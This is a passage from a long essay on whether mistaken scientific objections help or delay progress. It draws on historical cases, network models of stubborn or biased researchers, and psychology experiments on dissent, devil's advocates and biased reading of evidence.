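| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, 1935 | Quantum mechanics is incomplete, given locality | 29 years to Bell's theorem, 37 to an experiment | Tests of locality, quantum information |
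| Dingle, 1962 | One clock reads both 3 and 12 | Months | Very little |
| Herbert, 1981 | Messages can travel faster than light | Under two years | The no-cloning theorem |

All eight arguments, including Dingle's, have a definite conclusion, so they can be answered, though the answer may not be interesting. Explicit premises help more. Perry could see what to question because Kelvin had stated his assumptions. But nobody questioned them effectively for 33 years, so explicit premises also need opponents who examine them. Von Neumann's proof, which also stated its assumption in print, had a similar history.

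Whether a test is available mainly affects how long a mistake lasts. Poisson's judges could settle the matter with a lamp and a disc, but nobody in 1862 could date a rock or look inside the Earth, so Kelvin's figure stood. The 1935 argument also went untested for decades, yet it turned out to be the most fruitful of all. Like Poisson's and Herbert's arguments, it rested on a false assumption that experts in the field shared or could not easily find. Experts did not share Dingle's false assumption and could easily find it. Peres's reason for printing Herbert's paper amounts to the same criterion, which seems to separate the useful failures from the useless ones better than the other features do.

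An answer to a mistaken argument also has to reach the person who made it. In 1936 Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. As Lawrence Krauss recounts in Scientific American's *What Einstein Got Wrong* (2015), an anonymous referee, Howard Robertson, correctly explained the error. Einstein saw no reason to address the comments and withdrew the paper. He corrected it only after Robertson explained the problem to Einstein's assistant, Leopold Infeld, who passed it on. Einstein had plainly avoided a contrary view, but Robertson's persistence kept this from doing any harm.

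A mistake does more harm when its author has more authority over other scientists. Weinberg (2005), in *Einstein's Mistakes*, thinks Einstein's greatest mistake may have been to become "the prisoner of his own successes". General relativity had come from geometry, so he spent his last decades looking for a geometrical theory of electromagnetism and lost touch with the rest of physics. But Einstein, as Weinberg notes, never tried to make other physicists follow him or to fill posts with his disciples, so the mistake mostly harmed his own work. By contrast, geologists who doubted Kelvin often adjusted their figures for the Earth's age to match his.

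### What case histories cannot show

Historians mostly retell the mistaken objections that proved useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that scientists make 1,000 serious but mistaken objections and ten of them prove useful. If historians retell eight of the ten and five of the other 990, more than 60 per cent of the mistaken objections in their books will be useful ones, compared with 1 per cent of all those made. Tom Cornsweet, replying to Weinberg's essay in a letter to *Physics Today* (2006), pointed out that even a list of Einstein's mistakes covers only the ones he published. Weinberg (2006) agreed in *The value of Einstein's mistakes*, adding that historians can learn more from letters and diaries but that some of the past cannot be recovered.

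We also can't rerun history without the objection, and well-informed physicists can disagree about what would have happened even in a well-documented episode. In another of the letters, Goldhaber observed that people often say general relativity would have taken a very long time without Einstein, but that there is no direct test of this. As an indirect test, he argued that Einstein could have worked out a quantum theory of single photons soon after 1905, so the twenty years that other physicists took to reach quantum mechanics measure how far ahead he was. Weinberg doubted this because nobody in those years had the data on light to guide or confirm such a theory, whereas later physicists had a great deal of data on atoms.

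Sometimes there is evidence that a discovery could have been made without the mistaken argument that prompted it. The physicist James Park proved the no-cloning theorem in 1970, eleven years before Herbert designed his telegraph, but hardly anyone noticed. Physicists may still have needed a mistaken argument to see why the theorem mattered.

Whether an argument counts as mistaken also depends on when it is judged. In 1917 Einstein added a term, the cosmological constant, to his equations to allow a universe that neither expands nor contracts. After astronomers found that the universe expands, he regretted the term. In 1998 they found that the expansion is speeding up, as such a term would imply, and Weinberg concludes that Einstein's real mistake was "that he thought it was a mistake". Weinberg defends judging past science by present knowledge, arguing that scientists do know more than their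 predecessors. A historian who wants to identify failed objections has to judge this way, but some of the verdicts will change.

Chance also affects whether a mistaken argument helps or delays science. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun bends starlight and got half the correct value. Astronomers planned to measure the bending during an eclipse in 1914, but war prevented them. He had corrected his prediction by the time they measured it in 1919, and the result made him famous. If they had measured it in 1914, he might have found his error sooner, or his colleagues might have lost interest in the theory.

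Another weakness of the features in the table is that they come from cases whose outcomes are already known. A fair test would have people judge objections when they first appear, predict which will prove useful, and check the predictions years later. Peres made one such prediction in a referee's report, and it proved correct.

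## Mathematical models of communities with stubborn members

Physics and geology advanced even though Dingle never accepted the replies to his argument about the clocks and Kelvin never seriously doubted that the inside of the Earth was solid. So a research community can evidently progress even if some members do not follow the evidence, and some philosophers think it needs a few such members. Philosophers and economists have explored this idea by comparing open-minded and stubborn communities in mathematical models, which, unlike history, they can rerun.

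### Popper, Kuhn and Michelson

Popper thought science advances because scientists criticise theories and try to refute them. Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they accept a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, methods and model solutions, and work on the puzzles it leaves open. For about sixty years after Newton published his law of gravity, for example, astronomers could not make it fit the Moon's orbit. Some proposed changing the law, but by 1750 it was clear that the calculations had been wrong.

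In 1970 Popper wrote that Kuhn's normal scientist "has been badly taught", and that such people would endanger civilisation if they became the norm. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, argues that Popper misread Kuhn. Scientists have good reason to keep a well-supported paradigm when there is no better one, and since every paradigm has unsolved problems, scientists who abandoned a paradigm at the first difficulty would never learn how much it could explain. The misreading is understandable, since Kuhn called a 1963 paper *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*, but Schindler thinks such remarks are about how students learn.

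If Schindler is right, normal scientists follow the evidence. The American physicist Albert Michelson is a harder case. He looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether in 1881, and again with Edward Morley in 1887, and found none. The physicist Michael Nielsen explains in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, that this ruled out some theories of the ether but not all of them, so it was still reasonable to believe in the ether. But Michelson believed in it until he died, long after most physicists had accepted relativity. He was still doing experiments on the ether in the 1920s, but he did not revise his view. This probably did physics little harm, because his measurements were public and other people could draw their own conclusions.

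Kuhn thought that a scientific community benefits when its members disagree. He argued in 1977 that if all scientists chose theories by the same rule, they would all make the same choice at the same time, and nobody would be left to develop rival theories. Popper similarly wrote in 1975 that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", because a theory can show its strength only if someone defends it.

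### Sharing out the work

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that scientists can agree about which theory is best and still work on different ones. In an example with invented figures, ten chemists are trying to find the structure of a molecule, and each can use one of two methods. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is 0.8 × n/(n + 1) for method I and 0.6 × n/(n + 1) for method II. The chemists who use a successful method share one unit of credit equally.

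| Chemists on method I | Chemists on method II | Chance that at least one method succeeds | Expected credit for each chemist on I | Expected credit for each chemist on II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 72.7% | 0.073 | – |
| 8 | 2 | 82.7% | 0.089 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 3 | 83.5% | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 6 | 4 | 83.7% | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 5 | 83.3% | 0.133 | 0.100 |

If each chemist uses the better method, all ten choose method I. If they want credit, some will move to method II, where fewer people share it. They stop moving when six are on method I and four on method II, because anyone who switched after that would expect only 0.100 in credit. In this example, that is also the best division for the community.

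The philosopher Michael Strevens asked in 2003 why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He answered that a second discovery of the same thing adds little, so rewarding only the first steers researchers to where they are most useful. If only the first method to succeed earns credit in the example, and each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the chemists again divide six to four.

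None of these chemists is stubborn, since even those working on method II know that method I is better. Some of the diversity Kuhn wanted can therefore come from people working on different things, without anyone believing more than the evidence warrants. The model's weakness is that the chemists know each method's chance of success beforehand, which real researchers do not.

### Zollman's network

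The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities that have to learn which method is better, using research on stomach ulcers as his historical example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer studied biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers gave up the idea, dating from 1875, that bacteria cause ulcers, and worked on stomach acid instead. A Greek doctor who treated ulcers successfully with antibiotics could not publish his results and eventually had to pay a fine. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes most ulcers. Zollman thinks that the researchers who trusted Palmer's study behaved reasonably, but that the study had too much influence.

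In his 2007 model, simulated researchers, called agents, choose between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and the agents know this. Treatment B works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the agents know only that it works either slightly more or slightly less often than A. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, and then the same steps repeat.

1. Agents who think B is probably better give it to 1,000 patients. The rest use A.
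2. Each agent sees her own results and those of the agents she is connected to.
3. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule. The odds she gives to B being better are multiplied by (0.501/0.499)^(s − f), where s and f are the numbers of successes and failures with B that she has seen.

The simulation ends when all the agents are almost certain that B is better, or when all of them use A. In the second case they are stuck, because A's success rate is already known and nobody is testing B any more.

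The two treatments are so similar that 46 per cent of batches contain more failures than successes even though B is better. Suppose ten agents all start out 60 per cent sure that B is better. If everyone sees everyone else's results, there is about an 11 per cent chance that all ten will drop B after the first round. If they are arranged in a ring and each sees only her own results and her two neighbours', any one agent has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of dropping B after the first round, and if one does, the others will probably keep testing it.

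Zollman ran the simulation for communities of three to ten agents and found that the more they communicated, the faster they agreed and the more often they agreed on the worse treatment. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about a single person choosing for herself, because in the simulation each agent's choice also determines what evidence the others get.

In a second version, published in 2010, the agents do not know either treatment's success rate. Each agent's starting beliefs work like a record of imaginary past trials. An agent whose record shows two successes and two failures expects a success rate of 50 per cent, and three new failures lower this to 29 per cent. With 500 of each on record, the same three failures lower it only to 49.9 per cent. Agents in a ring did best when the records were short. Agents who saw all the results did best when the records could run to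 many thousands of trials, because these agents were too stubborn for one unlucky run to sway them all. Agents who were both very stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which it studies several rival hypotheses before settling on one.

These stubborn agents look at every result they receive, including those that contradict their views, and update correctly. They depart from the norm only by starting out more confident than their evidence justifies.

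### How far the result extends

Other philosophers cited Zollman's work as a reason for scientists to communicate less, or for some of them to be dogmatic. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far his results hold. They ran the 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each setting, with communities of 4 to 100 agents and success rates for B from 50.1 to 70 per cent.

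With ten agents and batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when B worked 51 per cent of the time, and it vanished by 52.5 per cent. It also shrank as the community grew. With 100 agents and B at 50.1 per cent, the ring chose the better treatment every time and the fully connected community 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected community took 20. Smaller batches made the advantage larger. Rosenstock and her co-authors concluded that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with similar treatments, few researchers and little data. They never found a setting in this model where limiting communication made a community less accurate.

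Sharing less data would be an odd response to a shortage of it. They suggest instead that agents keep testing both treatments, or that the community require a certain amount of evidence before dropping either. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld had found something similar in a 2016 model whose agents sometimes try the method they think is worse. A ring works better than full communication when agents do this rarely, but worse when they do it often.

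Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways to avoid settling on a theory too early, including larger communities and stronger prior beliefs. Limiting communication was only one of the ways that worked, and greater accuracy often required far more resources. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, weigh the benefits of such methods against the harm of delaying agreement on a successful theory. They would rather have central funding bodies pay for work on several approaches than encourage scientists to be stubborn. Funding can keep a second hypothesis under study without anyone having to misjudge the evidence, much as credit does in Kitcher's model.

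### Biased readers of evidence

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, accept or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes, is a clearer violation of the norm than a stubborn starting point. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added it to Zollman's model. When an agent receives a colleague's batch of results, she works out how probable it was, given her beliefs. If that probability is λ, she accepts the batch with probability

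λ^t

where t measures how biased she is. At t = 0 she accepts everything. If she thought a result only 5 per cent likely, she accepts it 22 per cent of the time at t = 0.5 and 0.25 per cent of the time at t = 2. She never rejects her own results.

In *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) found that communities with confirmation bias settled on the better treatment more often than communities without it, in every kind of network tested. They attribute this to biased groups learning more slowly and so exploring for longer. The bias helped little when the problem was easy, and it always delayed agreement.

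However, the formula also makes agents reject evidence that suits them. A batch of 1,000 trials has so many possible results that even the most expected one has a probability below 3 per cent, so at t = 1 an agent rejects at least 97 per cent of what her colleagues send. This is close to communicating less. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version in which the agent considers only which treatment a batch favours, and is more likely to accept the batch the more she already favours that treatment. This is closer to what psychologists mean by confirmation bias, and it also helped.

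The benefit disappeared when agents rejected every result whose probability was below a fixed threshold. Some communities then split into two camps, each permanently rejecting the other's evidence, and when the threshold was strict, fewer agents ended up with true beliefs. Zollman reported a similar danger in the abstract of a talk at the London School of Economics. Biased scientists did better than unbiased ones in his model, but small changes in who was connected to whom could turn an excellent community into an abysmal one.

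A simpler model by economists' standards makes the trade-off exact. Acharya, Park and Zaidman (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation*, consider people who choose one after another between two restaurants. Each has a private hint that is right with probability p, and sees what earlier people chose but not their hints. Unbiased people ignore their own hint once one restaurant is two customers ahead, and everyone after that follows the crowd. Now suppose that each person gives weight w to the belief that their own hint is right, and 1 − w to what the evidence supports. They will then hold out until the lead reaches some larger number k, and the crowd ends up at the better restaurant with probability

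p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If the hints are right 70 per cent of the time, this gives the following.

| Weight on one's own hint | Lead at which people start following the crowd | Chance that the crowd picks the better restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 93% |
| 0.45 | 4 | 97% |
| 0.50 or more | Never | No crowd forms, and 70% of people choose correctly |

Bias helps here because each person who follows their own hint reveals it to everyone who comes later. The early customers choose badly more often as a result. Acharya and colleagues prove that the best amount of bias increases with the number of people. But the bias is useful only because the customers cannot see one another's hints. Scientists who publish their data have less of this problem, though it may return when they read only one another's conclusions.

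### Distrust and selective sharing

Scientists may also discount evidence because of who produced it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed Zollman's model so that agents are less certain of evidence from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own. This could be reasonable, since you may doubt the experimental skill of someone you think is wrong about a treatment.

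Suppose agents place no trust in anyone whose degree of belief differs from their own by more than 0.5. An agent who gives B a 20 per cent chance of being better than A then ignores a colleague who gives it 90 per cent. She uses only A, so she gets no evidence about B from her own work either. Unless somebody with an intermediate view influences her, she will never change her mind. According to *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), agents who trust everyone's evidence equally always reach a consensus, though it may be the wrong one. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds that distrust can split a community whatever the structure of its network.

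In another variant, by James Weatherall, O'Connor and Justin Bruner, the scientists follow the evidence, but a propagandist chooses which results to share with the public. Their example was the tobacco industry, which publicised genuine studies that happened to find no harm from smoking. The propagandist in the model wants people to believe that the worse treatment is better, and shares only the results that support this. Policymakers update their beliefs based on these results and on what they hear from some of the scientists.

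Small trials are much more likely to mislead than large ones. If B works 55 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent, about 26 per cent of trials with ten patients will have fewer than five successes with B. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one trial in a thousand will have fewer than 500. Suppose a policymaker thinks B is equally likely to work 55 or 45 per cent of the time. If she sees only five small trials, each with four successes out of ten, she will lower the chance that B is better from 50 to about 12 per cent. All five trials are real and she has updated correctly, but she doesn't know that somebody selected them. In the model, policymakers can become confident that B is worse even when the scientists agree that it is better.

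Suppressing evidence therefore does more harm than interpreting it stubbornly. In Zollman's model, a stubborn agent who keeps testing a neglected treatment gives everyone else more evidence, whereas the propagandist leaves them with less without their knowing it. This also explains why scientists in Holman and Bruner's similar model with biased agents do better when they are well connected.

### Models whose agents hold theories

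In all these models a theory is just a treatment with a success rate. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, instead gave their agents two theories of burning, based on an eighteenth-century dispute. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something, so what remains should weigh less. According to the oxygen theory, it takes something in, so it should weigh more. Each agent estimates what both theories predict and assigns each theory a probability.

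For the first 80 rounds, sixteen agents saw solids lose mass when burnt, and after that they saw solids gain mass. The agents came to favour phlogiston, then became unsure of both theories, and then switched to oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues compare the unsure period to what Kuhn called a crisis. In another test, eight agents measured only the gas and eight measured only the mass. When the two groups exchanged only their estimates of what each theory predicts, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

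This is a useful correction to the idea that communication is dangerous. The gas group needed to know that other people had good evidence against its theory, and understanding the rival theory better was not enough. But the experimenters knew that oxygen was the right answer, and they gave the mass group the decisive evidence. If the better-informed group had been wrong, sharing its confidence might have spread a mistake, as Palmer's study did.

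*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) uses 2,301 simulations to study what happens when scientists copy whichever theories seem to work best. Each simulated scientist collected data from an artificial world, fitted a small neural network to it as a theory, and sometimes copied parts of a colleague's network. The scientists could judge theories only by the data they had collected, but Louis and Dubova could also check the theories against the rest of the artificial world. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, more so when the world was complex, and copying the most successful-looking theories made them overrate their theories even more. This copying weeded out poor theories efficiently, but the community tried fewer ideas and missed better ones.

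These scientists respond to the data they have, but do not look hard enough for data that would contradict their theories. Some of them prefer to take new samples where their theory already does well. A community can go wrong in this way even if its members are good at revising their views.

### Publishing what one does not believe

Dang and Bright argue that scientists need not believe what they publish. If they are right, a community could get the benefits of diversity without any false confidence. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter (2022) argues that researchers should believe their central claims, replying to Dang and Bright and others, such as Alexandra Plakias, who want to limit or drop this expectation.

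Plakias gives the example of a graduate student who publishes an argument against a popular position although she suspects it is right. Dang and Bright's example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in 1907 and 1908 that gamma rays and X-rays were streams of neutral particles. He wrote in print that they were "almost surely" material, but in private letters he claimed only that this was the best model available at the time.

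Buckwalter replies that the student can publish if she claims only what she believes, such as that a particular argument for the popular position fails. Bragg also often qualified his claims, which Buckwalter takes as a sign that he accepted this norm. Buckwalter adds that people are more likely to be right when they say what they believe, and that readers have to trust authors because they cannot check most of what happened in a laboratory. It would also be harder to object to hoaxes if authors could freely publish claims they thought false.

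The two sides are closer than they seem, since neither would let researchers misrepresent their data. Agents in the models need honest results from one another. An agent who doubted B but still tested it and reported what she found would help her community more than one whose doubts led her to give up on it. Buckwalter's argument from trust is strong for reports of evidence and weaker for conclusions, which readers can often judge for themselves. A good compromise would be to let people defend a hypothesis they doubt if they say so.

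In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Strevens offers a different account of what scientists owe one another. He thinks science works because of a rule that scientists may settle disputes in their official publications only by appeal to empirical tests. In private they may be moved by religion, beauty, ambition or dislike of a rival. Newton, for example, wrote at length on alchemy and theology, and Dwarkesh Podcast quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who studied these papers and called him "the last of the magicians". Newton's published case for gravity included none of this. According to Strevens, the rule works because scientists who want to win an argument must produce more evidence.

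Strevens's account explains how Michelson could be useful to people who thought he was wrong, and it asks much less of individuals than the norm of following the evidence. But arguing in public with data is not enough if people can choose tests that cannot count against their views. The philosopher Martin Carrier cites Torsten Wilholt's example of a study of whether the chemical bisphenol A, which acts like oestrogen, is a health risk. The researchers argued from data, but they used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, so their test could hardly have found the harm it was supposed to detect.

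Carrier thinks that individual scientists need not be neutral, because opponents with different commitments will expose one another's assumptions. For example, archaeologists once assumed that prehistoric men hunted and women gathered, and they overlooked women's graves that contained weapons until colleagues with a different view of the sexes examined them. But rivalry alone does not explain why scientists agree so much more often than religious or political opponents do. He therefore argues that scientists must also share an "epistemic attitude", which includes a willingness to let their claims be tested and to yield to the better argument. This attitude is most of what the norm of following the evidence requires.

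The models support him to some extent. In the models by Gabriel and O'Connor and by O'Connor and Weatherall, communities tolerate stubborn members as long as each still has some chance of changing her mind, but they split permanently when some members stop listening altogether.

### What the models leave out

Rosenstock and colleagues describe such models as "how-potentially" stories, which show what might happen in a real community and where to look for it. They cannot show which real communities resemble which model. In Zollman's model, stubbornness does not help a field with many researchers, large samples and clear differences between theories, and no one has measured how many fields are like that. But researchers can use models to explore things that they cannot explore with experiments. Zollman (2025) points out that experimenters might rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten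 people, but hardly among ten thousand.

Agents in these models also agree on what the evidence is. Each batch is a count of successes, and everyone interprets it the same way. Palmer's colleagues could not have corrected his mistake by collecting more biopsies and staining them as he did, because somebody had to use a different stain. The agents also never think of a new theory. Even in the model of Hallgren and colleagues, they have both theories from the start.

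The most serious omission in these models is mistaken arguments, since their agents make no arguments at all. An agent can be wrong about a success rate, but she cannot derive a surprising consequence from a theory she rejects, as Poisson did, or rely on a hidden premise that somebody else discovers. A stubborn agent gives her colleagues only more data. The models therefore give some support to the idea that communities can benefit from stubborn members, but they cannot test whether a strong mistaken argument helps a theory.

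## Experiments on argument, dissent and contrary evidence

The agents in mathematical models have only the biases their designers give them, and they cannot argue. Psychologists have measured how people choose and read contrary evidence. They have also tested whether debate and dissent help people do this better, including in some experiments where the dissenters were wrong.

### Choosing what to read

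Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion and then pick articles to read from a list of titles, half supporting their opinion and half opposing it. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues pooled 91 such studies with nearly 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to choosing the supporting article two times out of three.

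People avoid contrary views, but only moderately. This tendency was stronger among people who were less sure of their opinion, as would be expected if they feared being persuaded. Participants preferred contrary information when it would help them with something they were trying to do. Scientists are often in that position, since a referee may well raise arguments against a theory that its author has not read.

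Some researchers doubt that people often avoid contrary evidence on purpose. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* cites Freedman and Sears, who argued that people see mostly information they agree with because of their education, work and friends. Similarly, a scientist who reads only the journals of her own school sees little contrary evidence without deliberately avoiding it, but the norm of following the evidence requires her to look for it. People also have motives other than defending an opinion. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, people who had read about a threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information, though the researchers call their conclusions tentative.

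### Reading mixed evidence

Someone who does read the other side may read it unfairly. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared different states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Students saw each result first, then a description of the method with criticisms of it.

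Many people cite the 1979 experiment as proof that contrary evidence backfires. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) found no such backlash in three large survey experiments. In an appendix to the published version (2020), they also followed the 1979 procedure exactly with 118 people online. Ratings in the table are on a scale from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
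|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well researchers had conducted the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| How well researchers had conducted the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in attitude after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

In both experiments, people thought the study that agreed with them was better, and said that reading both studies had strengthened their original view. Guess and Coppock accept these results but dispute what they mean. Lord and colleagues asked students how far their attitudes had moved, but did not compare their attitudes before and after. None of the later researchers who made this comparison found that the two sides had moved apart. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people's ratings were substantially biased, and that this bias was associated with the attitude change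 they reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but only infrequently.

The 1979 experiment also had no control group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned how much evidence on each side each person read. Supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence, whichever side it favoured. Guess and Coppock later corrected some participant counts and estimates in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, but the finding stands.

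It can be reasonable to rate a study as worse because it contradicts what you believe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks half of all studies are good and the other half useless, and that good studies are right 90 per cent of the time and useless ones half the time. She should then put the chance that a study is good at 60 per cent if it finds deterrence, but only 34 per cent if it finds none. The contrary study should still lower her confidence in deterrence from 80 to 63 per cent, and after one study of each kind she should be back at 80. Unequal ratings are therefore compatible with following the evidence, but in this example growing surer after balanced evidence is not. In the direct comparisons, people seem to have rated studies unequally much more than they grew surer after balanced evidence.

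Even so, readers can learn to judge evidence more fairly. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and their bias disappeared. Kelly's account of following an argument depends on much the same question, and people can apparently get closer to that ideal by asking themselves that question.

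### Groups and the four cards

In a task Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 4 cannot break it whatever is on the back. Usually about one person in ten gets it right.

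David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 students in 1998. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 per cent solved it. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 15 of the groups (75 per cent) solved it. If only 9 per cent of people can solve the task alone, a group of this size has about a 40 per cent chance of including one of them, so only about eight groups would be expected to succeed even if every solver convinced the rest of the group. Unless the 20 groups happened to contain unusually many solvers, some groups must have worked out together what none of their members could do alone.

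Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explained such results in 2011 by proposing that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. If so, people should be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, because they are making a case, but demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Confirmation bias would then do little harm in a group whose members disagree, since each person finds the best arguments for one side and the others find the faults.

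In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, tested whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants gave reasons for their answers to some problems and then judged other people's reasons for different answers. One of the arguments presented as someone else's was in fact their own. In two experiments, 56 and 58 per cent of those who did not notice this rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when it was bad. The results support the claim but cannot show why reasoning evolved.

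In the experiments in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, people did the card task in competitive auctions instead of discussions, so their interests conflicted. They learned as much as cooperating groups did and applied what they had learned to new problems. The researchers attribute this to feedback from wins and losses and to the pooling of information, both of which scientists also get when they compete for credit.

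But in a later review, Moshman notes that groups can also be less rational than their members, and that much depends on their size and on whether people respect reasons and one another.

### Dissenters who are wrong

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s provide the simplest evidence that a mistaken objection can be useful. A participant had to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length, after several people secretly working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. People who did this task alone hardly ever made a mistake, but participants went along with the group on about 37 per cent of these trials. When one of Asch's helpers gave a different answer that was even further from the truth, the error rate fell to 9 per cent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth concludes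 that any challenge to the majority, even a wrong one, frees people to disagree with it.

Asch's dissenter offered no argument, and his participants could already see the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, studied mistaken dissent on a harder problem. Groups of three students acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's notes gave only part of this information, listing three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. To find out that C was best, the students had to share the points that each of them alone had.

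Before the discussion, each student named a favourite. The researchers used these choices to form groups that agreed or disagreed.

| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members have the whole file | 19 | 100% |
| All prefer the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, but all prefer weaker candidates | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

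The third row matters most. Every member of these groups started out wrong, but the groups succeeded more than three times as often as those whose members were all wrong in the same way. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. In one of the groups that agreed, members only exchanged preferences and did not mention a single fact.

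These dissenters had something like a strong but mistaken argument. Their premises were reasonable, since a candidate with four good points and two bad ones does look better than one with three of each, but their conclusion was false. Their arguments helped because the others had to bring out facts in reply.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A gap as large as the one between 7 and 26 per cent would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If three of the 28 agreeing groups had succeeded instead of two, that probability would have been about 11 per cent. The researchers also could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with people's existing preferences.

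Earlier results were mixed. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985, they expected disagreement to help, but only 12 per cent of groups with opposed factions succeeded, compared with 24 per cent of groups without them. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, 50 per cent of groups succeeded when every member preferred a different candidate, compared with 5 per cent when there was a single dissenter. But there were only three candidates, so every group in which all the members disagreed had to include someone who was right from the start. The 2006 experiment is the first in this series to separate the benefit of disagreement from the benefit of having someone who is right, and its result for mistaken dissent needs a large replication.

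### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

If mistaken dissent helps, groups could try to create it by asking someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority regardless of their own view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how Nemeth and her colleagues tested this. Each participant considered a compensation case and exchanged arguments with others, who were secretly following a script. In one condition, everyone agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In the other two, one person argued for a high figure, using the same arguments each time. Participants in one of these conditions thought he meant it, while those in the other thought the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

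Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their own opinion, whereas a sincere dissenter prompted them to think more widely. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then counted and graded the solutions people came up with when they faced a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe what he argued, one known to disbelieve it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did best. He beat even the advocate known to believe his own arguments, which suggests that the role itself makes people take the arguments less seriously.

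This is true of employees and managers as well as students. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 of them into groups of three and tracked what information they looked for. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop them from mainly seeking support for the group's favourite, partly because it affected how confident they were. But a devil's advocate is probably better than nothing. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard one made better judgements than those who did not.

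These results suggest a drawback to letting scientists defend hypotheses they doubt as long as they say so, because the admission may make readers less willing to reconsider their views. They also support Mill's view that people should hear objections from those who believe them, though an insincere objection can be just as sound.

### An hour in the laboratory and decades of research

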